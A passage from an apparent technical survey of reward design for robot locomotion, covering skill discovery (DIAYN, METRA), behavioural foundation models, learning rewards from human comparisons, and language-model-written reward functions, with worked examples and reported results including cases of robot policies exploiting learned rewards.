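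Unlike a fixed reward, the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's behaviour. If a robot finds a strange posture that scores well, that posture appears in the next batch of training data and its score should fall. This works only if the discriminator's input features distinguish the posture from the target motion. With forward velocity as the only feature, $D$ stays at 0.5 for a dragging robot that moves at the right speeds, however long the discriminator trains.

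## Discovering a range of skills and selecting from them

The designer has to know in advance what the behaviour looks like in order to match a distribution or a recording. Skill discovery uses neither a target nor a task reward. One policy learns a set of different behaviours, and the designer then picks one, combines several or trains one further. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, an influential method of this kind.

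### Mutual information as a reward

The policy receives an extra input $z$, which identifies a skill. If the skills really differ, an observer who sees the robot's state should be able to guess $z$. Mutual information measures how much the state reduces the uncertainty about the skill:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{z,s}\big[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing skill $z$. The term $p(z \mid s)$ is the probability that a robot in state $s$ is using skill $z$. Nobody can compute it exactly for a walking robot, so a discriminator $q(z \mid s)$ learns to estimate it. Replacing one with the other gives

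$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{z,s}\big[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid s)\,\|\,q(z \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better discriminator brings the bound closer to the true value. DIAYN uses the quantity inside that term as the reward:

$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

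With four equally likely skills, $-\log p(z)$ is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

| Probability the discriminator gives to the skill in use | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 (no better than chance) | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.92 |

The term $-\log p(z)$ is the same for all four skills, but Eysenbach and colleagues keep it because $\log q$ is never positive. With $\log q$ alone as the reward, an agent would do best to end the episode quickly, as imitators do under GAIL's $\log D$ reward. Adding $-\log p(z)$ makes the reward zero or more whenever the discriminator does at least as well as chance.

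### The DIAYN algorithm

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a skill at random at the start of an episode and keep it until the end.
2. Run the policy with the skill as an additional input.
3. Give each state the reward above, using the discriminator's current estimate.
4. Update the policy to earn more reward, and update the discriminator to predict the skill from the state.

In DIAYN, the policy and the discriminator both do better when the skills are easier to tell apart, whereas in adversarial imitation the policy is trained to fool the discriminator. This shared goal avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial training. DIAYN also gives the policy a small bonus for acting randomly, so skills have to keep well away from each other's states to stay recognisable despite the random actions.

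Eysenbach and colleagues draw every skill equally often throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, instead learned $p(z)$, the distribution from which skills are drawn. It drew the more diverse skills more often, so only those improved, and it soon used just a handful.

Without any task reward, the simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, but also to flip and fall over. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. The simplest way to use these skills is to score each one on the task and keep the best. Training the best skill further on the task reward was faster than starting from scratch, but this comparison left out the training needed to discover the skills. Another program can also learn to switch between skills, which is how the half-cheetah learned to jump hurdles.

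A designer with a recording of the desired behaviour can instead choose the skill most likely to have produced it, according to the discriminator. For the half-cheetah, this worked for standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not for a handstand.

### Goal-reaching and empowerment

Goal-reaching is a special case in which the designer fixes the discriminator instead of training it. Gu and colleagues let $z$ be a target value for the features $o(s)$ and set $q(z \mid s)$ to a bell curve centred on $o(s)$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

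$$\log q(z \mid s) = -\frac{\lVert z - o(s)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

If $o(s)$ is forward velocity and $z$ is 0.5, the reward is highest at 0.5 metres per second and falls with the square of the error. The designer has to supply the distribution of goals $p(z)$, but knows what every $z$ means. With a trained discriminator, the designer has to watch each skill to find out what it does.

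Both methods are related to empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. An agent's empowerment is the largest mutual information it can achieve between its actions and the states that follow. A robot stuck in a hole has none, while a robot whose four actions reliably lead to four different places has at least 1.39 nats. DIAYN treats whole skills as the actions, but it keeps $p(z)$ uniform instead of searching for the distribution that maximises the mutual information.

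### What the discriminator observes

As in distribution matching, the changing reward can't measure progress, so Gu and colleagues estimate mutual information from the trained policy's behaviour. They run each skill, make a histogram of the feature values it produces, and subtract the average entropy of these histograms from the entropy of the pooled values. If the feature is speed, for example, and every skill produces the same histogram, the estimate is zero.

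They compared two versions of DIAYN with eight skills each. The discriminator receives only the body's horizontal velocity in the version they label DIAYN, and the whole state in DIAYN_FULL. The table gives mutual information in nats, averaged over ten training runs. The maximum for eight skills is $\log 8$, or 2.08.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 1.815 ± 0.201 | 1.115 ± 0.268 | 0.927 ± 0.128 |
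| DIAYN_FULL | 0.490 ± 0.156 | 0.034 ± 0.006 | 0.071 ± 0.007 |
| Goal-reaching | 1.626 ± 0.157 | 1.218 ± 0.192 | 0.769 ± 0.146 |

Both versions are scored only on control over velocity, so part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. DIAYN_FULL rewarded the ant for differences anywhere in the state, and the ant found the easiest ones by learning to hold slightly different poses. Its skills may be perfectly distinguishable and still score almost nothing for control over velocity. Conversely, the ant that learned from velocity had less control over its height and two of its rotation angles than the ant that learned from the full state.

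The half-cheetah results show that a method can produce varied movement without giving a designer control over it. The pooled speeds had an entropy of 5.52 under the full-state version, DIAYN_FULL, and 5.16 under DIAYN, so DIAYN_FULL's speeds were at least as varied. But they depended much less on the skill, so a designer could not have used $z$ to choose the speed.

Skill discovery therefore requires the designer to choose features, as distribution matching does. The designer must specify that the ant's speed should vary, though no longer how fast it should go. Limiting how sharply the discriminator's output can change also helped substantially. With this limit, DIAYN learned to move a humanoid in several directions, which Gu and colleagues believe nobody had reported before.

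### From distinguishable skills to distant ones

Mutual information doesn't depend on how far apart the skills are. With exact sensors, a robot standing still is as easy to distinguish from one creeping forward at a centimetre per second as from one running. Once the discriminator can identify every skill with certainty, the reward can't rise any further, so it provides no incentive to learn harder skills.

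Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, rewarded distance instead of distinguishability, and counted a change of state as larger if the current skills found it hard to achieve. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measured distance in time. A network $\phi$ maps each state to a point in a small space, and the policy receives a reward for moving through that space in the direction $z$:

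$$r_z(s,s') = \big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top} z, \qquad \lVert \phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert \le 1 \ \text{ for states one step apart}$$

The limit means that the distance between two points can't exceed the number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. Suppose a robot controlled at 50 steps a second needs 0.2 seconds to raise a foot and 10 seconds to walk 5 metres. The two foot positions are then at most 10 units apart, while the start and end of the walk can be up to 500 units apart.

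METRA's rewards along a run add up to $(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^{\top}z$, so of the states visited, only the first and last matter. A robot that keeps raising and lowering its foot gains nothing overall, while one that walks away can earn a total reward of up to 500. Potential-based shaping has the same form but sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode. METRA does not, so the final state affects which policy is best.

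Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated tasks. METRA was the only one that discovered ways for a quadruped and a humanoid to move around when the policy saw only small camera images. Methods that try to visit as many states as possible mostly produced chaotic movement, because a body with many joints always has new poses to try. The designer can send the robot to a goal $g$ without further training by setting $z$ to the direction from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$.

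One weakness is that $\phi$ treats distance as the same in both directions. A robot may fall over in 25 steps and need 100 to get up, but $\phi$ can place standing and lying at most 25 apart. METRA also favours moving as far as possible rather than at a chosen speed. In *Constrained Skill Discovery*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024) replaced the maximisation with a target for the size of each movement in the small space. They report skills that are more stable and easier to control, and a real ANYmal quadruped accurately reached arbitrary positions. The only other rewards used in training were standard regularisation terms.

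### Pretraining without a task, then prompting

Behavioural foundation models extend the idea from a set of skills to a policy that a designer can prompt with a reward, a goal or a motion. The main approach uses two networks, $F$ and $B$, which each output a list of $d$ numbers. Their product predicts how often the policy for skill $z$ will later visit a state $s'$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data. Expected return depends only on these visits and the rewards, so the same prediction serves for any reward $r$ on states:

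$$Q_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s')\,B(s')\big]$$

$Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. During pretraining, the policy learns, for each $z$, to choose actions that make $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$ large. Giving the policy $z_r$ should then produce behaviour that does well on $r$, although the policy never trained on $r$.

| Prompt | How to compute $z$ |
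|---|---|
| A reward | Average $r(s)B(s)$ over a sample of states |
| A goal | Take $B$ of the goal state |
| A motion | Add up $B$ over the next few frames, and repeat as the motion goes on |

Without other guidance, this kind of pretraining tends to produce only a few, poor policies when the body is complex. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a discriminator that rewards movement resembling about 29 hours of human motion capture. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid. On 45 rewards it had never trained on, it reached 61% of the return of policies trained separately for each reward by TD3, a standard algorithm. A larger version reached 72%. Working out the prompt and running a ten-second episode took about 12 seconds.

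Fifty people then compared videos of Meta Motivo and TD3. They judged that both methods accomplished the reward tasks about equally often, but found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in only 4%. TD3 therefore earned higher returns without being judged better at the tasks. The rewards did not specify a style of movement, so Meta Motivo took its style from the motion data. It did worse on movements that the data hardly covers, such as those on the ground, and its falling and standing sometimes looked unnatural.

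*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a real Unitree G1 robot. A single model followed dances, moved between poses, and walked, crouched or sat in response to simple rewards. Because $z_r$ is linear in the reward, adding a reward for raised arms to one for walking backwards made the robot do both. It also got up by itself after people pulled it to the ground. When standing on one leg with an extra 4 kilograms on its torso, the robot lost its balance within 5 seconds. Searching for a better $z$ in simulation let it balance for more than 15 seconds without changing the networks.

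The model still depends on motion recordings, in this case 40 motions with a total length of 2.4 hours, and on six hand-weighted penalties:

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Joint beyond its limit | −10 |
| Rolling of the ankles | −4 |
| Slipping feet | −2 |
| Contact between parts of the body | −1 |
| Orientation of the feet | −0.4 |
| Abrupt changes in commands | −0.1 |

The same reward prompt can also produce different behaviour, because $z_r$ depends on which states go into the average. Li and colleagues found that different random samples of states produced a variety of acceptable movements when the reward was for raised arms. When it was for standing still, a few of the samples gave very poor results in simulation. Samples from the recordings worked better for ordinary walking, while samples from the robot's own practice worked better for crouching and turning. A designer should therefore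 test the particular $z$ that the robot will use.

Work in 2026 has removed some of the limits. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that a simpler way of learning the state features is competitive, including on a humanoid. The first models could not perceive terrain, which *P-BFM* (2026) addresses. *I-BFM* (2026) adds the state of objects, so that rewards can be defined for handling them. *BeJEPA* (2026) adds control over the robot's final position in the world, and outperformed a version of BFM-Zero retrained with the same position data.

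### Steering discovery away from bad skills

The discovery objective does not favour safe skills over dangerous ones. Falling is easy to recognise, so DIAYN rewards it as much as walking. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) describes a half-cheetah that learned to roll in all directions because rolling made its skills more diverse.

Yang's remedy uses a foundation model, a large model pretrained on general data, to score how well each state fits the designer's intentions. The scores scale the discovery reward, so a new way of rolling receives little reward. The half-cheetah stopped flipping and rolling, and agents learned to avoid hazardous areas. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rate how much two skills differ in meaning, based on the user's prompt. On robot-arm tasks, this method found more diverse skills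 than five other methods, and the user could select a skill with a sentence.

Other methods use human feedback directly. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) trains a model on people's choices between pairs of trajectories and restricts discovery to regions the model rates as desirable. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), people label behaviours by meaning, and a predictor trained on the labels rewards relevant skills. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses a weight to balance diversity against human preferences. With a negative weight, the method discovered skills contrary to human values, so a sign error can make a safety measure promote harmful skills.

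On a real robot, a bad skill can cause damage before anyone can reject it. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) therefore puts a safety constraint on each skill separately, since the average over all skills could meet the constraint even if one skill always made the robot fall.

These methods depend on the scores, preferences or costs being right, and each of these is a new proxy that training can exploit. A foundation model that scores single images might rate a robot that drags a hind leg as highly as one that trots, since a leg on the ground looks normal in any one frame.

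### Looking for a trot among the skills

Suppose a designer runs DIAYN on the Go2 with four skills and forward velocity as the only feature. If one skill trots at 0.5 metres per second and another drags its hind legs at the same speed, the discriminator can only guess between them, and each earns a reward of 0.69 instead of the 1.39 it would earn if it were identified with certainty. Training will push the two skills towards different speeds, but the reward does not depend on gait, so the skill that ends up at 0.5 metres per second may be the one that drags its legs.

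With the four foot contacts as features, a trot, a pace, a bound and standing still would be perfectly distinguishable, and each would earn a reward of 1.39. Four standing poses, each with a different foot raised, would earn the same reward and are much easier to learn. METRA would rule out these poses because they cover no distance, but it would reward a dragging robot as much as a trotting one if both covered ground equally fast.

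Combining discovery with a simple task reward is more promising. When Gu and colleagues added a forward-running reward to DIAYN, the ant learned several different gaits. For the trot, the designer could reward movement at 0.5 metres per second and give the discriminator the foot contacts as input. The skills then have to differ in their foot contacts while all moving at the right speed. One of them may be a trot, but this is not guaranteed, and the designer again has to choose how to weight the two rewards.

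The designer still needs a criterion for choosing among the discovered skills. Selecting by speed alone could pick the dragging skill, which the trot metric of Sadikoglu and colleagues would reject. Using a flawed criterion to choose among a few skills is less risky than training on it, because the chosen skill can exploit the flaw only if discovery happened to produce a skill that does. If 5% of skills exploit the flaw, a set of eight has about a 34% chance of containing at least one. A set of 1,000 almost certainly contains one, and it may well have the highest score. Training the chosen skill further on the same criterion brings back the full risk of reward hacking.

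To use a reward to prompt a behavioural foundation model for a two-beat rhythm, the designer would have to add the necessary clock or memory to the state before pretraining. A recording of a trot avoids this because its frames already contain the rhythm.

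## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A designer who can't describe a trot in words or numbers can usually recognise one on video. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses this ability. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the predicted rewards. Developers of language models use the same idea under the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

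Earlier researchers had tried learning a reward from human comparisons on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to deep networks and simulated robots with many joints, and most later methods build on it.

### From choices to rewards

Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip $\sigma$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

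$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma_1)-\hat R(\sigma_2))}}$$

If the predicted returns are 3 and 2, the probability that a person prefers the first option is e³/(e³ + e²), which is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

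Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the person's choice. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so less probable choices change the model more.

The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. Returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, and if all clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes none of the probabilities. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether an average step should earn 1 or −1. As with a hand-written reward, this difference matters if a fall ends the episode. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero and used episodes of fixed length. They fixed the length mainly because ending an episode at a fall reveals part of the task.

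The formula also assumes that people hardly ever get an easy comparison wrong. When the predicted returns differ by 10, it gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000 that a person will choose the worse clip, so one mistaken click has a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises the probability to 5% and cuts the loss to 3. People may also have other biases. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, warns that the model may infer people's preferences poorly if nobody knows what those biases are.

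### What to show, and when

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard algorithm updates it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or skips the pair.
3. The reward model updates to fit all the comparisons so far.

Researchers used human comparisons to teach the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time, while the policy trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. On eight standard simulated control tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to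 nearly match training on the true reward.

The clips lasted one to two seconds. Single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to clip length. If a trotting robot changes feet every quarter of a second, a one-second clip shows two full cycles, while a single frame can't show whether the legs alternate. The reward model still scores one step at a time, so it can reward the rhythm only if its input includes a clock or some past frames.

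People comparing video clips can't judge what the clips don't show. The original control tasks penalised large motor torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because torque can't be seen on video. A designer who wants an efficient gait would have to add a penalty for effort by hand.

To choose which pairs people would compare, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons collected so far. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

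The person should keep making comparisons throughout training, though less and less often. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

### Fewer comparisons

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made two main changes to reduce the number of comparisons needed. An untrained robot mostly twitches, which gives a person little to judge, so their agent first spends 10,000 steps seeking out unfamiliar states. They also switched to an algorithm that learns from old experience as well as new. The rewards stored with old experience come from an outdated reward model, so the method recalculates all of them whenever the model changes.

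The hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, far fewer than the other method's 900, although nobody ran the two methods side by side on this task. In another test, a simulated two-legged walker trained on a benchmark's hand-written reward had learned to earn top scores while walking on one leg. The researchers used 200 comparisons to train it to walk on both legs.

Many of the reported savings come from tests in which a program makes the comparisons using the true reward. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such a program with real people on seven simulated datasets. The average score was 78.6 with the program and 75.5 with people, but on one walking dataset the score was 108 with the program and 91 with people.

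Prior knowledge can further reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from the designer's existing reward and learns only a correction to it. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) needed the user to rank only four clips. They first trained one policy that takes five numbers as input: speed, pitch, and a score each for trotting, pacing and bounding. The user describes a behaviour such as "happy", a language model proposes four settings, and the user ranks the results. The ranking gives six pairs, from which the method estimates the five numbers without retraining the policy. In simulation, the mean squared error of the estimate was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the four candidates were random and 0.82 when the language model chose the numbers alone. In a live test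 on a real quadruped, five people preferred the result to the alternatives 77% of the time.

Human comparisons suit the trot well, because many users could not say how a trot differs from a pace but could rank clips of both. However, four clips are enough only because the user chooses among gaits the designer has already specified with hand-written reward terms.

Vision-language models can also make the comparisons in place of people, which saves human time but replaces human judgement with the models'.

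### Asking for more or less of a quality

A choice between two clips conveys very little, and people often know more precisely what they want to change. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) developed two versions of a method that lets users ask for more or less of a named quality, such as step size or softness of movement.

In the global version, the developer ranks clips by each quality, such as softness. A model learns to score the qualities with the Bradley–Terry formula, predicting which clip is softer instead of which is better. A second model takes a list of target scores and learns to give higher returns to clips whose scores are closer to the targets. It needs no further human labels, because the first model supplies the scores. The user sees a behaviour from the middle of the range and asks for more or less of a quality, and each answer halves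 the remaining range.

In the local version, the reward model learns from pairs of clips that differ slightly in one quality. Given the current behaviour and a request, it rewards a small but noticeable change in the requested quality and no change in the others. This version can in principle cover any number of qualities, but suitable pairs are harder to collect.

Guan and colleagues tested both versions on 20 target behaviours per task. The table shows how many targets each version reached and the average number of answers it needed when it succeeded.

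| Task | Global version | Local version | Ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 100%, 4 answers | 95%, 5 answers | 100%, 85 answers |
| Lifting arm | 100%, 3 answers | 70%, 12 answers | 60%, 160 answers |
| Changing lanes | 95%, 4 answers | 70%, 7 answers | 100%, 162 answers |
| Snake | 85%, 4 answers | 55%, 6 answers | 5% |

The counts leave out the roughly 200 labelled clips that each version needs to learn two qualities, which are reused for every later user. The answers came from a program that measured each quality exactly, so real users would probably need to give more answers. With a tolerance five to ten times tighter, the global version reached only 55% to 80% of the targets. Both versions did worse near the extremes. In one case, the walking robot did not lengthen its steps when the target score rose, so the search got stuck.

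For the trot, a developer could order clips by how high the hind feet rise. If the range is 0 to 10 centimetres, the robot would first show a lift of 5 centimetres. A user who asks for more would see 7.5, and one who then asks for less would see 6.25. Four answers narrow the range to about 0.6 centimetres. However, users can adjust only the qualities that the developer labelled. If those are step size and softness, a user who notices the hind legs dragging cannot ask for a higher lift.

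### Accurate on test clips, wrong in use

A reward model can reproduce people's judgements accurately and still lead to bad behaviour if those judgements are wrong. In work OpenAI described in 2017, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to hold the object. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have helped.

The reward model can also fail when every judgement is right. Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task, all made by a program that used the true reward. The models predicted the program's choices on new clips almost perfectly, but policies trained with these models often failed.

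| Simulated task | Accuracy on new clips | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the failing policy than to the policy trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the training.

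In nearly all the clips for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, instead of a short distance between them. The two measures are equivalent in front of the face, but behind it the difference turns negative and the predicted reward keeps rising, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training clips, and the arm learned to spin at speeds that no clip contained.

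High accuracy on new clips can hide such errors when the behaviour is rare, because the new clips come from the same source as the training clips. A high correlation between a proxy and the true reward can hide them too. If 1% of clips show a robot dragging its hind legs, about 2% of pairs include such a clip, so a model that overrates dragging but ranks every other pair correctly is at least 98% accurate. A policy trained with this model can still have a large regret, which is the difference between the best possible policy's true return and its own.

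Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, made the problem worse by giving the reward model more coincidences to learn from. Missing inputs also made it worse. In the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model had no information about the food, although a policy with the same missing information succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. Simulated human errors in the comparisons sharply reduced the policies' performance, while the reward model's test accuracy stayed high.

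In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found the same gap with comparisons made by people. They used the learned reward to plan rather than to train a policy. At each step, a planner generates 256 variations on what an imitation policy would do, scores them with the reward model and acts on a weighted average. A harder search puts more weight on the variations with the highest scores.

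One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of a simulated arm opening a drawer. When the researcher preferred one clip, that choice matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the reward model was 97% accurate on held-out pairs. The imitation policy opened the drawer in all ten runs. With a hard search on the learned reward, the arm never opened the drawer in 20 runs. It pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and the true return fell by 76%.

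The likely cause was 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When all 300 pairs were in their true order, the arm opened the drawer in six of ten runs. It never opened the drawer without those 55 pairs, even when the rest were in their true order. The planner had to choose between very similar movements, and the comparisons lacked the information it needed.

In another drawer experiment, a reward model was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the plans under consideration. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem in a reward model that judges robots from images, where the evaluation hid errors on the cases that optimisation makes more common. But on a window-opening task, harder search helped at every number of comparisons that Bakshi and Bose tried.

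### Remedies

Bakshi and Bose tested several ways to protect the planner. The table shows true returns on two tasks, including sliding a plate.

| Method | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no planner | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, lower scores where five reward models disagree | 801 | 261 | 406 |
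| Calibrated search | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Hard search on the true reward | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Penalising disagreement between models helped substantially in only one of the three cases. Models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, so they can all give a bad plan a high score.

Calibrated search limits how far the planner may depart from the imitation policy, using the same $\chi^2$ measure as the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. To set the limit, someone picks the better plan in each of 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans. If the reward model agrees with these choices on a share $c$ of the pairs, its estimated correlation with the true return is $\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$, which is 0 when they agree on half the pairs and 0.71 when they agree on three quarters. The lower the correlation, the less the planner may depart from the imitation policy, and at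 zero it treats all the candidate plans equally.

This prevented the worst failures, but in all three cases the planner still did slightly worse than the imitation policy alone. With the human labels, the planner never searched. The figures also hold only if the 100 pairs are ranked perfectly. The drawer opened in only five of ten runs when the ranking came from the researcher whose comparisons had trained the reward model, and in all ten when a second researcher did the ranking. A designer should therefore ask someone else to check a learned reward.

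The most useful change was to collect comparisons on the planner's own behaviour. Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 drawer labels for such clips. Hard search then scored 834, and 975 with the penalty for disagreement, which is better than the imitation policy. This fits the finding of Christiano and colleagues that people should keep providing comparisons during training. By contrast, when Tien and colleagues penalised policies for leaving the training data, performance became even worse because the policy could exploit the penalty too.

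People can also give a reason with each choice. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used reasons such as "avoids collisions" to direct the reward model to the features that matter. Their model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as others when conditions changed, and policies trained with it performed up to twice as well on new tasks. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses reasons, and adds the learned reward to an ordinary task reward so that the comparisons only have to cover qualities such as smoothness and safety. For the trot, the task reward could cover speed while people compare gaits and give reasons such as "the hind legs drag". The reward model can use that reason only if its inputs include foot contacts or leg positions.

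## Describing the behaviour in words

A person who explains a choice between two clips by saying that "the hind legs drag" is describing behaviour in words. Given a description such as "trot forward at 0.5 metres per second" and an account of the simulator, a large language model can write a reward function as program code. A standard algorithm trains a policy with this function, a judge scores the policy, and the language model revises the code. Human designers repeat the same steps by hand, as did nearly all the practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues.

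### One round of the search

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of this loop. Its language model receives a task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define its variables, such as the positions of a robot hand's fingertips. It gets no template and no example of a reward. It writes several reward functions independently, because any one may fail to run or produce a useless policy.

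*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces one round of Eureka on a task in which a simulated arm has to press a button:

1. The language model writes eight reward functions.
2. A program checks that each one runs. All eight pass.
3. A standard algorithm trains one policy on each reward for a million steps.
4. The benchmark measures how often each policy presses the button. The best reward gives a success rate of 89% and the worst gives 0%.
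5. The search keeps the best reward and discards the other seven. The language model receives its code, along with a record of how each term (reaching, pressing and centring) changed during training, and writes a revised version.

The spread from 0% to 89% shows why the search doesn't rely on a single attempt. If only one reward in four were good, a batch of eight would still contain at least one good reward 90% of the time.

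The record in step 5 helps show why a policy failed, which a success rate alone can't do. If the reaching term rises during training while the pressing term stays at zero, the arm is getting to the button without pushing it, so the language model can change only the pressing term. When Ma and colleagues removed this record and reported only the task metric, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

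The original comparison with human-written rewards, from 2023, used GPT-4 and covered 29 simulated tasks with ten different robots. Each task had five searches of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round, for a total of 400 trained policies. The resulting rewards did at least as well as the ones published with the benchmarks on 24 tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The training settings favoured the human-written rewards, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings for them. But the search selected its rewards using the same metric as the comparison, and a person with 400 training runs might also have improved on the published reward.

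Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the human reward, and the results beat both that reward and the search from scratch. They suspect people know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them. The code generated by *Text2Reward* (2023), another early system, matched or beat expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks.

The specification in these experiments included a task metric as well as a sentence, because step 4 needs one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not match what people want, or may not exist, so they tried replacing it with a person who watched a simulated humanoid run and typed comments on its gait. They showed 20 other people two videos, one of the humanoid trained with these comments and one of a humanoid trained with the best automatically selected reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with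 comments, although it ran a little slower.

### Filling in the numbers for a planner

The language model can have a smaller job. In the system that Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, describe, engineers write the reward terms in advance and the model only sets their numbers. The reward has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

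where $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target, $\psi_i$ is the target, $n_i$ turns the difference into a cost that is smallest at zero, and $w_i$ is a weight. For body height $h$, the difference is $h - \psi$. To make a robot dog crouch, the model might set $\psi$ to 0.15 metres, and if the user then says "a bit higher", it only has to change that number.

A first prompt has the model expand the user's sentence into a fuller description of the motion by filling in a template, and a second has it turn that description into weights and targets. Without the first prompt, the model often wrote a reward for an open drawer but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

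A planner repeatedly searches for the next few actions that score best under the current reward, without training a policy, so the user sees the result of an instruction almost at once and can correct it. After four instructions, a simulated quadruped stood on its hind legs and did a moonwalk. The system reliably completed 90% of 17 tasks with this quadruped and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a language model that could only combine ready-made skills.

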